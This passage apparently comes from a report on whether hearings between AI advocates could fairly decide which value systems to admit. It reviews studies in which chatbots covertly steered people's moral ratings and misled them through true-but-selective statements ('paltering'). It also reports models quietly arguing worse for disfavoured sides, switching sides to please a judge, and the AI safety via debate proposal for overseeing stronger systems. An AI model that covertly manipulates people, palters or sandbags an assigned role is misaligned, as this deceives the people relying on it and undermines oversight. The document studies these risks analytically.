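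This is encouraging, but correction would be harder in a hearing. The researchers told people that the first AI had deceived them and gave the correcting AI the full conversation and the first AI's instructions, and nobody disputed the correction. An advocate for System P would dispute it and might accuse its opponent of lying, and the adjudicator would have no announcement saying which side was right. An opponent could also "correct" claims that were true.

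The researchers measured belief straight after the correction and did not follow participants up, so these experiments don't show whether false beliefs would have faded by themselves. This matters for any plan to make adjudicators wait a few months and vote again, because waiting would filter out bad arguments only if their effects faded faster than those of good ones.

One successful correction would not necessarily make her better at spotting the next misleading argument, either. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), corrective conversations with AI build no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

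### Holding advocates to the truth

In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as effective as before when arguing against conspiracy theories, but lost more than half its effect when arguing for them.

Part of that loss arose because the AI did not really support the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began by supporting the theory, then ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, so the overall average of +4.8 implies a rise of roughly 8 points in the rest. When the researchers compared only topics on which the AI was willing to argue either side, the case against the theory was stronger by 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1).

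The smaller figure is more relevant to a hearing, because an advocate has to keep arguing its side. If System Q's advocate abandoned its case halfway through, the people who hold Q would have good reason to call the hearing unfair.

The AI could mislead people even with accurate claims. In the third experiment, an automated fact-checker scored the accuracy of the AI's claims from 0 to 100. The average was 90 when the AI argued for a theory and 91 when it argued against. Belief in the theories still rose when the AI argued for them. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The AI can dwell on suggestive facts, leave out the context that would explain them, or put two true statements side by side so that the listener infers a connection.

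System P's advocate might say that scientists disagree about which systems are conscious, that one respected theory implies the punished minds feel nothing, and that people have been wrong before about machines that seemed to suffer. All of this could be true. But if most other theories implied that the minds did suffer and the advocate left that out, the adjudicator would get a false picture, even though a line-by-line fact-check would find no errors. This is a good reason to have an opposing advocate, who could supply the missing information.

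So truth does not seem to have an advantage by itself when an AI is free to argue for either side and the listener is unsure. It has one when the AI has to be accurate, but the advantage is modest if the AI keeps arguing. Suppose an adjudicator starts at 50, hears one advocate for System P and one against, and the two effects add up, which nobody has tested. With the figures from the first experiment, she would end at about 52 and admit P. If the advocates could make only accurate claims, she would end at about 47 and exclude it. A slightly more skilful advocate for P could reverse the exclusion without lying.

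The rule also worked because GPT-4o could apparently identify which of its claims were false and avoid them. An advocate arguing about the inner lives of minds that do not exist yet might not be able to identify its false claims, so it could mislead the adjudicator even while trying to follow the rule.

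## Can conversation with an AI change what people find morally wrong?

A hearing would end in a moral judgment. An adjudicator who believes that System P's victims can suffer still has to decide how wrong it is to create minds in order to punish them. The experiments on policies and conspiracy theories did not measure judgments of that kind, but a few recent experiments did. They found that short conversations with AI can change how wrong people think something is, though they tested only mild wrongs.

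### Steering people's ratings of wrongdoing

Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong ran the most direct test, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They showed 53 people, with an average age of 23, eight short descriptions of bad behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved on a similar scale. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and repeated both ratings.

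For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with the participant and tried to change their rating without telling them. If the participant had rated the act above 5, it raised mitigating points, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to undo the harm. If the rating was below 5, it raised aggravating ones, such as harm the wrongdoer should have foreseen. For the other four, a different chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

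| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Rating just after | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (26 people steered both ways) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Argued for leniency (all 47 who returned) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (the same 26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else (the same 26 people) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

On a 0–100 scale, the immediate shift towards leniency in the larger group would be about 6 points and the shift towards strictness about 16. The AI persuaders in the British policy experiments moved people by about 13 points.

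Acts that participants rated about 7.5 on average at the start were still rated 6.8 two weeks later. That is well above the midpoint of 5, so the average participant did not go from thinking an act seriously wrong to thinking it acceptable. The standard deviation of the ratings grew from 0.69 to 1.21 over the two weeks, so some people moved a good deal further than others.

Views about punishment barely moved when the chatbot argued for leniency. Among the 26 people steered both ways, the average fell from 6.52 to 6.35, which could be chance. So participants came to see the acts as slightly less wrong without clearly wanting less punishment. A verdict, like a punishment, is a decision about what to do, so an advocate who softened an adjudicator's moral judgment might still fail to change her vote. But the chatbot's instructions mentioned only the immorality ratings, and an advocate trying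 to change the verdict might do better.

### How much of the shift was persuasion?

The chatbot argued high ratings down and low ratings up, so regression to the mean would look just like persuasion. Someone who rates an act 8 may have been in a severe mood, and will then tend to give a rating closer to their usual one the second time. The flat average for the other four acts does not rule out regression, because high ratings falling and low ratings rising would cancel out.

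Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the unsteered acts in the same way, into those participants had rated above 5 and those rated below. Neither group's ratings changed detectably during the chat about cats and dogs, while the steered ratings did. This is fairly good evidence that regression does not explain the immediate shift, although the result for leniency was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

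The results after two weeks are less convincing. By then the high ratings of unsteered acts had fallen too, as expected from regression to the mean, while the steered ratings had stayed roughly the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, and some of it probably did. But the gap between steered and unsteered ratings had narrowed, so part of the fall from 7.5 to 6.8 would probably have happened without steering.

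Even with the split, the experiment cannot separate the effect of steering from the effect of five minutes' reflection, because the unrelated chats gave participants no reason to think about the act. Talking a case through with a neutral partner might also move people away from an extreme rating.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants did not notice the steering. The evidence is indirect, since nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to influence them. But the conclusion fits an earlier experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's statements swayed answers to moral dilemmas. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of the participants in that experiment said the statements had not influenced them.

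### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

It matters for a hearing whether people change their moral views because of the reasons they hear. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. The 663 British participants marked their answer on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, read advice from GPT-4o to choose the selfish option, and answered again.

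One group of participants read sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group read a recommendation without reasons, which the researchers padded to a similar length by restating the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, including a forecast by fortune-telling squirrels.

The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons did not detectably increase the shift. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this reversal, so it needs to be replicated. People who read the sensible reasons reported rethinking their answers more than people who read no reasons, although their answers had not clearly shifted any further.

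Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the advice as long as it seems good enough. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) found much the same in *Justification optional*. Their 1,269 participants accepted advice given with reasons no more readily than advice given without them, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human adviser.

The adviser's record did not seem to affect its persuasiveness either. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, with 490 people, the AI had earlier given some participants useless advice, such as telling one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. Participants rated this AI as much less trustworthy, yet its later advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma was about as persuasive as advice from an AI that had been sensible throughout.

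This is surprising given the results on conspiracy theories, where an AI lost most of its effect when it had to argue without evidence and reasoning. Perhaps people already know everything relevant about breaking a promise to an uncle, so the reasons tell them nothing new. An adjudicator learning about System P would hear many claims for the first time, so reasons might influence her more.

If she simply deferred, she would have to choose between two advocates with opposite recommendations. She might side with the one whose case contained no obvious mistake. That habit would protect her from an incompetent advocate, but not from a skilled advocate for System P, who would avoid obvious mistakes.

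### Changing how people reason about morality

An advocate could also try to change the adjudicator's general approach to moral questions before mentioning System P. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o to test whether this is possible. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on killing, and the other favored whatever would produce the best overall outcome.

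The researchers measured people's moral inclinations with 20 dilemmas, each involving a harmful act. In ten of them the harm brings about a greater good, so rules and outcomes favor different answers. In the other ten the harm is not worth it, so rules and outcomes both count against the act. If a person rejects a share *a* of the acts that are not worth the harm and a share *b* of those that bring about a greater good, their outcome score is *U* = *a* − *b* and their rule score is *D* = *b*/(1 − *U*). Someone who rejects nine of the first ten and four of the second ten has *U* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.8. The method scores rules and outcomes separately because a person can care a lot about both, or about neither. The researchers report the scores on a standardised scale.

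In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the chatbots and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone once more. The rule-based chatbot raised the average rule score from −0.23 to 0.60, and the outcome-based chatbot raised the average outcome score from −0.24 to 0.60. Both changes were about as large as the typical difference between people at the start. After two weeks the scores were 0.37 and 0.44, so most of the change had lasted. But these were the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot, and some people may have remembered their answers.

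The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. Both chatbots again moved people in the expected direction. Participants then gave their views on 11 proposed policies that neither chatbot had been set up to discuss, including one that would allow any method of interrogating terrorists, even torture. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which lowered their agreement with this policy by an estimated 0.31 points on a 7-point scale (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60). The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect through people's concern for outcomes (+0.07, confidence interval −0.14 to +0.29). These estimates cover only the part of each chatbot's effect that runs through the measured inclinations, and they are valid only if those inclinations shape views on policy rather than the other way round.

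Making people more focused on outcomes did not make them clearly more willing to allow torture, which is mildly reassuring. However, the rule-based chatbot made people less favorable to almost every policy on the list, including assisted dying and mandatory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues think the chatbot made people wary of endorsing anything that might break a moral rule. An adjudicator this wary might exclude System P, but she might also exclude System Q, whose members only want to remake themselves.

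### Has anyone tried to make grave wrongs seem acceptable?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried to persuade people that slavery, torturing the innocent or cruelty to animals is acceptable. The torture policy comes closest, but neither chatbot argued for it, and some people already think that torturing terrorists is justified. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found in *It's the Thought that Counts* that many AI models will argue for grave wrongs to a simulated listener. They did not test whether real people would be persuaded, and they note that experiments on harmful topics can be ethically infeasible.

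That objection is strong, because researchers who succeeded would have made some participants more tolerant of atrocities and could not be sure of reversing the change afterwards. The gap in the evidence may therefore last.

A few studies have covered related topics. Karakaş and Jaeger (2024), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, asked 101 people about eating meat before and after a conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and less inclined to think it natural or necessary, but no less inclined to think it normal or nice. This moved them towards condemning a practice, whereas System P's advocate would need to move people away from condemning one.

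Jordan Sheen's master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), is closer in that respect. It used GPT-3.5, a much older model, to argue for controversial policies, including legal markets in human kidneys, which many people find repugnant. Attitudes shifted, and some of the overall change remained 18 weeks later. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Still, unlike System P, which has only victims, a kidney market has willing sellers and patients whose lives it would save.

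### Two ways to read the evidence

Perhaps strong moral convictions are hard to change by argument. Lyu and colleagues review research suggesting that people often suspect a hidden motive when someone tries to change their moral principles, and that moral judgment depends heavily on emotion, which reasoning may not affect. If so, a half-point shift in views about nepotism is very weak evidence that conversation could change views about acts that nearly everyone would rate 9. In Hong Kong, views shifted less when people already thought an act wrong, which fits this explanation, although regression to the mean could account for some of the difference.

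The other possibility is that nobody has tried very hard to change people's moral judgments. The chatbot in Hong Kong had five minutes per act, and its instructions said the change need not be drastic. The advice about the laptop was four sentences long. A hearing could last for weeks. All of these experiments also used models well behind the current ones.

Small shifts might also add up. Suppose an adjudicator rates System P at 9 and each conversation lowers her rating by half a point, as the chatbot did in the larger group. After eight conversations, or 40 minutes, she would be at 5. But that half-point drop was also a fifth of the distance from 7.5 to the midpoint of 5. If each conversation closes a fifth of the remaining distance, she would be at about 5.7 after eight conversations and would never quite reach 5. The experiments don't show which description is better, because nobody has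 argued repeatedly with the same person about the same wrong.

The effect of each conversation would also fade, which would slow the process. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the rule-based chatbot's effect had shrunk by more than a quarter after two weeks. An advocate who spoke to the adjudicator every day might persuade her faster than the effect faded, though the opposing advocate would be trying to persuade her too.

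A five-minute conversation with a chatbot probably would not make an ordinary person accept the punishment of innocent minds, and nothing measured so far suggests that it would. But there is almost no evidence about long hearings with much more capable advocates, and the small shifts seen so far are not a good reason to be confident that people's moral judgments would hold in one.

System P's advocate might not need to change the adjudicator's moral convictions. The adjudicator could remain certain that it is evil to make innocent minds suffer and still vote to admit System P, because the advocate had falsely persuaded her that these particular minds feel nothing.

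## What does fairness between opposing advocates require?

If System P's advocate makes a false claim about the victims, the adjudicator's main protection is the other advocate, who can expose it. That protection is weak if the other advocate is much less capable. Courts have long dealt with unequal opponents, and European human rights law has the best-developed standard for how unequal they may be.

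### Equality of arms

Under the standard lawyers call equality of arms, each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage against its opponent. The European Court of Human Rights treated this standard as part of the right to a fair trial in *Dombo Beheer BV v The Netherlands* (1993). Its judgment in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005) arose from a very lopsided contest.

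In 1990, McDonald's sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel over a six-page leaflet that accused the company of, among other things, destroying rainforest, selling food linked with cancer and exploiting children through its advertising. Both defendants were involved with London Greenpeace, a small campaign group unconnected with Greenpeace International. Steel sometimes earned about £65 a week as a part-time bar worker, and Morris was an unemployed single father. Legal aid, which pays for lawyers when people cannot afford them, did not cover libel, so they represented themselves.

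| | McDonald's | Steel and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Legal costs estimated at over £10 million | About £40,000 in donations |
| Lawyers at the trial | Senior and junior barristers experienced in libel, with solicitors | Volunteers on three occasions, otherwise none |
| Daily transcripts | Paid for at about £750 a day | Free at first, later bought at £25 a day, about three weeks late |

The trial took 313 days in court over two and a half years, the longest in English history. It involved 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. English law required the campaigners to prove that the leaflet's claims were true. They proved some of them, including the claim that McDonald's exploited children through advertising, but not others. After an appeal, Steel owed the company £36,000 and Morris £40,000.

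The two campaigners' inexperience seems to have hurt their case. Before one hearing in the Court of Appeal, they dropped six of their seven arguments, wrongly believing they could raise them again later. Morris had also signed a statement in an unrelated housing case that referred to leaflets "we had produced". He said it should have read "allegedly produced", and his solicitor confirmed the mistake in a letter. The campaigners assumed the letter would count as evidence and learned too late that it would not. The trial judge relied heavily on the statement when he found Morris had helped to produce the leaflet.

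The British government replied that the judges had made up for the imbalance. The trial judge had rephrased the campaigners' questions to witnesses and waived some formalities, and the appeal judges had done their own research. The Court of Appeal had praised the trial judge's "care, patience and fairness". The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the judges had done their best but still found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to a fair hearing. It held that in a case this complex, neither the judges' help nor occasional help from volunteers was "any substitute for competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer".

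The Court held that a state need not "seek through the use of public funds to ensure total equality of arms", provided that each side has a reasonable opportunity to present its case and neither is at a substantial disadvantage. How much help a party needs depends on what is at stake, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well the party can represent itself. In an earlier libel case, the Court decided that a journalist named McVicar, who had to prove one main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks, could manage without legal aid.

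The Court's reasoning applies fairly well to a hearing over a value system, although the Convention was not written for one. The stakes would be far higher than £40,000, the arguments would probably be harder than those about nutrition science, and few holders of System Q could answer an AI advocate on their own. By the Court's criteria, only a small gap between the opposing advocates would be acceptable. The judgment also gives reason not to rely on a sympathetic adjudicator to make up for a weak advocate.

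### A test that assumes a competent judge

Equality of arms compares the two parties and assumes that the judge can follow both. It therefore covers gaps between the advocates but not gaps between the advocates and the adjudicator.

The adjudicator's ability was a separate issue in the McDonald's case. Juries normally heard libel cases in England then, except in trials that needed a long examination of documents or a scientific investigation. Mr Justice Bell ruled that this was such a case and heard it alone. After the evidence closed, he took six months to write a 762-page judgment.

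So English law dealt with adjudicators who might not cope by replacing them with a more capable one. That may not work in a hearing over System P. If the dispute depends on a theory of consciousness that no human can check, replacing a panel of citizens with professors will not help much. Deferring to an AI system would bring back the problem of choosing which system to trust.

### How much difference an advocate makes

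The Strasbourg judges thought a lawyer might have won the campaigners some of the rulings they lost, but nobody can rerun the trial to find out. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, came close to such a rerun by studying people charged with murder in Philadelphia who could not afford a lawyer and were assigned one almost at random. Since April 1993 a clerk had assigned every fifth such defendant to the city's public defenders and the rest to private lawyers appointed by a judge. The two groups, 480 and 2,677 people, were broadly similar in age, criminal record and neighbourhood, so large differences in their sentences probably came from the lawyers.

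Many defendants changed lawyers after the first assignment. At a later hearing, 59.2% of those assigned public defenders still had them, and 15.5% of those assigned appointed lawyers had switched to public defenders. The assignment therefore raised the chance of having a public defender by about 44 percentage points. In their simplest analysis, the researchers estimated a public defender's effect by dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.44. For example, 26.2% of defendants assigned appointed lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those assigned public defenders. Dividing this 6.7-point difference by 0.44 gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points, or 16 after adjusting for the details of each case.

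| Outcome | Average for people assigned appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | No clear difference |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a 19% reduction) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (a 62% reduction) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter (a 24% reduction) |

The result on life sentences is the most convincing because it holds with and without the adjustments, and when the researchers compare only people charged in the same case. The result on murder convictions is weaker because it is statistically significant only after adjustment, and would not remain so after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Anderson had worked as a lawyer in another unit of the defenders' organisation, but he and Heaton had no influence over who got which lawyer.

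Courtroom eloquence was probably not the main reason for these differences, since clients of the public defenders were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, perhaps often to a lesser charge that carried no life sentence. The judges and lawyers whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed pointed to preparation. The public defenders drew salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and had their own budget for expert witnesses. The appointed lawyers worked mostly alone for low flat fees and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert.

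This suggests that equally capable models would not be enough to make a hearing between AI advocates fair. Suppose Q's advocate is allowed to interview a thousand members and commission new research on whether they regret being remade, while the opposing advocate has only a file to work from. The opposing advocate could be the same model and still lose because it lacked evidence. The advocates would also need similar time, computing power, and access to witnesses and experts.

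### Equal means or equal influence

Even when both sides have the same resources, one may be unable to use them well. Political theorists have met this problem in deliberative democracy, the view that public reasoning, as well as voting, makes collective decisions legitimate. Jack Knight and James Johnson argued in 1997 that citizens in such a democracy need an equal capacity to take part effectively, which equal resources do not guarantee. For example, two people may both have the right to speak at a public meeting, but if only one can understand the budget, they do not take part as equals.

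Fabienne Peter, in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, groups Knight and Johnson with others who take this demanding view, and argues that it limits what the public can debate. Somebody has to decide which abilities matter and how far to equalise them, and the more of these contested value judgments the organisers build into the rules, the fewer remain open to debate. A weaker rule that equalises only all-purpose means avoids this problem but may leave some people without an effective voice. Peter concludes that there is reason to be cautious about the demanding version and perhaps to prefer the weaker one.

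The same dilemma would arise more sharply in a hearing. Organisers who promised only equal means could give each advocate the same computing budget and number of days, but if they promised equal influence, they would have to keep helping whichever side was failing to convince people. System P's advocate might fail because System P is abhorrent. If the organisers helped that advocate until it won as often as System Q's, they would remove the difference that the adjudicator is supposed to detect.

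Fairness therefore requires the advocates to be equally skilled, while each case stays as strong or weak as it really is. An advocate's skill is hard to measure separately from the strength of its case, because it shows only in how well the advocate argues a particular case.

### Two copies of one model

Two AI advocates may be unevenly matched even if they are copies of the same model with the same resources, because the model might argue better for one side than for the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives consistently, whether or not it believes anything in the human sense.

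The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models: o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. One question was whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked each question five times, then again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated one another in pairs, each taking three turns of about 200 words. In the main format, each model argued both sides of every question. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, and no humans did.

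All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. The same was true in consultancy, where a single model argued to the judge without an opponent. If this holds for the models used in a hearing, two copies of a model that rejects System Q would not be evenly matched, because the copy arguing for admission would be less persuasive.

Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare the quality of paired arguments. The same debater had written both arguments in each pair about the same question, one for its own answer and one against it, and GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. It tended to pick the argument against the debater's own answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though models were less persuasive when they argued against their own answers.

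Human liars often give longer and more elaborate accounts, and the researchers suggest a parallel, though they doubt that AI systems work the same way. Another possibility is that an unpopular position needs more evidence to persuade anyone. Either way, organisers could not check that two advocates were matched just by grading their briefs for clarity and evidence, because the copy arguing for System Q might get the higher grade and still lose more often.

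It is less certain that the models' beliefs caused the difference. When a question has two possible answers, one debater can argue for the answer it favours while the other argues against the answer it favours only if both favour the same one. That answer may be easier to defend. The judge, Haiku, may also have favoured it, since it chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it does not remove this problem. The study is a good reason to test for a handicap, but weak evidence of how large it would be, especially with human adjudicators.

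A test of fairness would have to separate the effect of the advocate from the strength of the case. Suppose organisers hold 100 practice hearings about System Q, using two copies of a model that rejects it, and exclusion wins 70. The 20 wins above an even split could come from exclusion having the better case, from the model arguing less well for admission, or from both. The organisers couldn't tell how much each contributed, even if they made the copies swap sides, because the copies are identical.

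The organisers could then repeat the exercise with two copies of a model that accepts System Q. If this model's handicap is just as large but works against exclusion, and the effects add up, exclusion should win 50 + *e* − *r* hearings. Under those assumptions, if exclusion wins exactly 50, then *e* and *r* are both 10, and half of its original lead came from the model. This test requires a model that accepts System Q, and there might not be one.

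Using a different model for each side would raise an older problem, because some models are better debaters than others. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, o3 won more than 70% of its debates in the main format. The order of speaking also mattered. When the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying, it won significantly more often in five of the six pairings. This order effect would be easy to fix by having both advocates file each round of arguments at the same time.

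Organisers should also assign each AI advocate its side. When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described a judge whose views conflicted with theirs, the models often switched to the side the judge seemed to prefer. If adjudicators were disgusted by System Q, an AI advocate that could choose its side might never argue for Q.

### Who controls the advocates

The companies that build the models could also influence the result. In their discussion of AI persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues consider a contest in which both sides can use the most capable systems. Even with equal access, power would go to the companies instead of the users, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

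Suppose every leading developer forbids its models to defend the creation of minds for punishment. That rule is sensible for a public chatbot, but in a hearing it would leave System P without a capable advocate. Few people would mind. However, a developer could write the rule broadly enough to cover any value system that most customers find repellent, and System Q would then lose its advocate too. The hearing was meant to determine which of the two deserves to be excluded, but the developer would have already decided that.

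An open refusal would be easier to notice than a model that accepted the assignment but argued slightly less well, and the developer might not have intended the weaker arguments. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes drifted into arguing against the conspiracy theories it was meant to defend, without being asked to.

The worry is greater if the developer would gain from System Q's exclusion. The developer would then be supplying a rival's advocate, as if McDonald's had picked the campaigners' lawyer. As a precaution, an independent body could test both advocates on practice cases, or each side could choose and train its own model within an equal budget. The second option has a serious drawback, because System P's holders would end up with an AI system trained to make cruelty sound reasonable, and they could use it outside the hearing.

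Hackenburg and colleagues also think that the richest actors may get the most capable systems first, but that cheap and widely available AI could instead help small charities and activists compete with well-funded rivals. An AI advocate that could read 40,000 pages and prepare questions for the next day's witnesses could have removed much of Steel and Morris's disadvantage, even if it wasn't as good as McDonald's lawyers.

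### When one side has more to explain

Even when two advocates are equally skilled, one may have a harder task. An opponent of System Q needs about ten seconds to say that its members want to destroy themselves and let something else take their place. To answer, Q's advocate has to explain what makes someone the same person over time, why gradual change might preserve that identity, and what the members understood when they consented. If both advocates get equal speaking time, Q's may run out before the adjudicator has heard the full defence.

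The burden of proof has a similar effect. The campaigners had to prove a long list of claims about food, farming and wages, and whatever they failed to prove counted against them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this burden in principle but objected to their having to carry it without legal aid. By the same reasoning, if a hearing requires Q's holders to prove that their plans harm nobody, their advocate should get the time and evidence to do so.

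Extra time for complicated cases would reduce this problem, but System P's advocate would ask for it too. It would argue that nobody can understand why the punished minds feel nothing without first spending a month on the theory of consciousness. The organisers could not refuse because they think the theory is wrong, since the hearing is meant to decide whether it is. If they agreed, the adjudicator would face a month of technical argument that she might not be able to check.

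A workable rule might let either side ask for more time, give the opponent the same amount, and set an upper limit for both. Some cases would still be only partly explained. The limit protects the adjudicator's attention but disadvantages the side whose truth is more complicated to explain, and nobody can know in advance whether that will be System Q's side or the side speaking for System P's victims.

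### What matching can and cannot secure

Matching opposing advocates would be worthwhile even if it never changed a verdict. The Strasbourg judges found Steel and Morris's trial unfair because the two could not present their case effectively, without deciding that they should have won. The trial would have been unfair even if every finding against them had been correct.

People whose values were excluded would have to give up their share of the future, perhaps for good. If System Q's holders lost after a hearing with matched advocates, they would at least know that someone had put their case about as well as anyone could, and that their opponents had to answer it. This is a form of respect, and it might make them more willing to accept the result without a fight. Matching the advocates would also give System P's future victims a voice and prevent the richer side from winning just because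 it could afford the better advocate.

Treating both sides equally does not guarantee a correct verdict. The public defenders in Philadelphia won shorter sentences for their clients, but Anderson and Heaton could not say which sentences were deserved. Equally good lawyers would have made the sentences of similar defendants more alike, but those sentences could all still have been too harsh or too lenient. A coin toss would treat the two sides equally, and nobody could buy the result, but it would admit System P half the time.

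## Should a contest between equal advocates lead to the right answer?

People hold hearings because they expect argument to reach the right answer more often than a coin toss would. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of when it should. Two opposed advocates lead even a weak judge to the truth in some models but leave her no better informed in others. The models differ mainly in what they assume the judge can check.

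### When advocates can hide evidence but not forge it

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) makes the classic economic case for competition between advocates who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose both advocates in the hearing over System Q have a survey of members who have already remade themselves. If few members regret the change, Q's advocate will produce the survey, and if many do, the opposing advocate will. One side always gains by disclosing it, so the adjudicator will see it even if she did not know it existed. The same reasoning applies to every other piece of evidence, so she ends up as well informed as the advocates.

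With only one advocate, the judge would have to be shrewder. If Q's advocate produced no survey, she would need to know that one existed and infer that its results were bad. Milgrom and Roberts found that a judge who is this sophisticated, and who knows enough about the subject and what the advocate wants, may not need competition. For a less sophisticated judge, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for what she lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

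*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition for full disclosure, which is that somebody must want the truth known, whatever it is. A hearing with two possible verdicts and an advocate for each should meet this condition, because any fact that bears on the verdict helps one side.

It would be harder to ensure that the side that wants a fact known can reveal it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can reveal which patients its own drug suits, or say nothing.

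| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | Each sells to 25% of patients | 1 sells to 40%, 2 to 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 1 sells to 20%, 2 to 40% | Each sells to 34% |

Each company earns more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing, although both companies would sell more if both revealed their test results. The problem goes away if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each would then want to expose the other's failures. Organisers of a hearing would need a similar rule, because if only Q's holders could let investigators into their communities, the opposing advocate could not reveal what went on inside.

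Opposed advocates may also work harder than a neutral investigator. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which an employer cannot observe the effort that goes into gathering evidence. In this model, hiring two advocates with opposite aims produces more evidence than hiring one unbiased agent, or costs less.

All of this assumes that the adjudicator can read and evaluate what the advocates show her. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that in their model nobody can drown out an opponent's information with useless messages, because the judge processes everything without effort. A person facing two AI systems that can each write about 300 words a second can't do that. And although she can read a survey, she may be unable to tell whether a proof that P's victims feel nothing is valid, even if an advocate shows her every line.

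### When lying is harder than refuting a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses arguments that are too hard for the judge. It proposes that people could supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves by making two of them debate. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

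"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to a point she can check, without comparing every possible destination. If both debaters are good enough, she can infer from the outcome of that line who is right overall.

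The method can reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob asks how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of her new figures must be false, so he picks a half with a false figure and asks her to split it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check herself.

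Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake in the small check at the end. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

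They also say that the debaters must be roughly equal, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. This is the best theoretical reason for matching the advocates in a hearing. But their debaters choose their positions and may even agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A hearing would assign the sides, and one advocate would be rewarded for getting System P admitted. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, that advocate should still lose, but it would be trying to mislead the adjudicator throughout.

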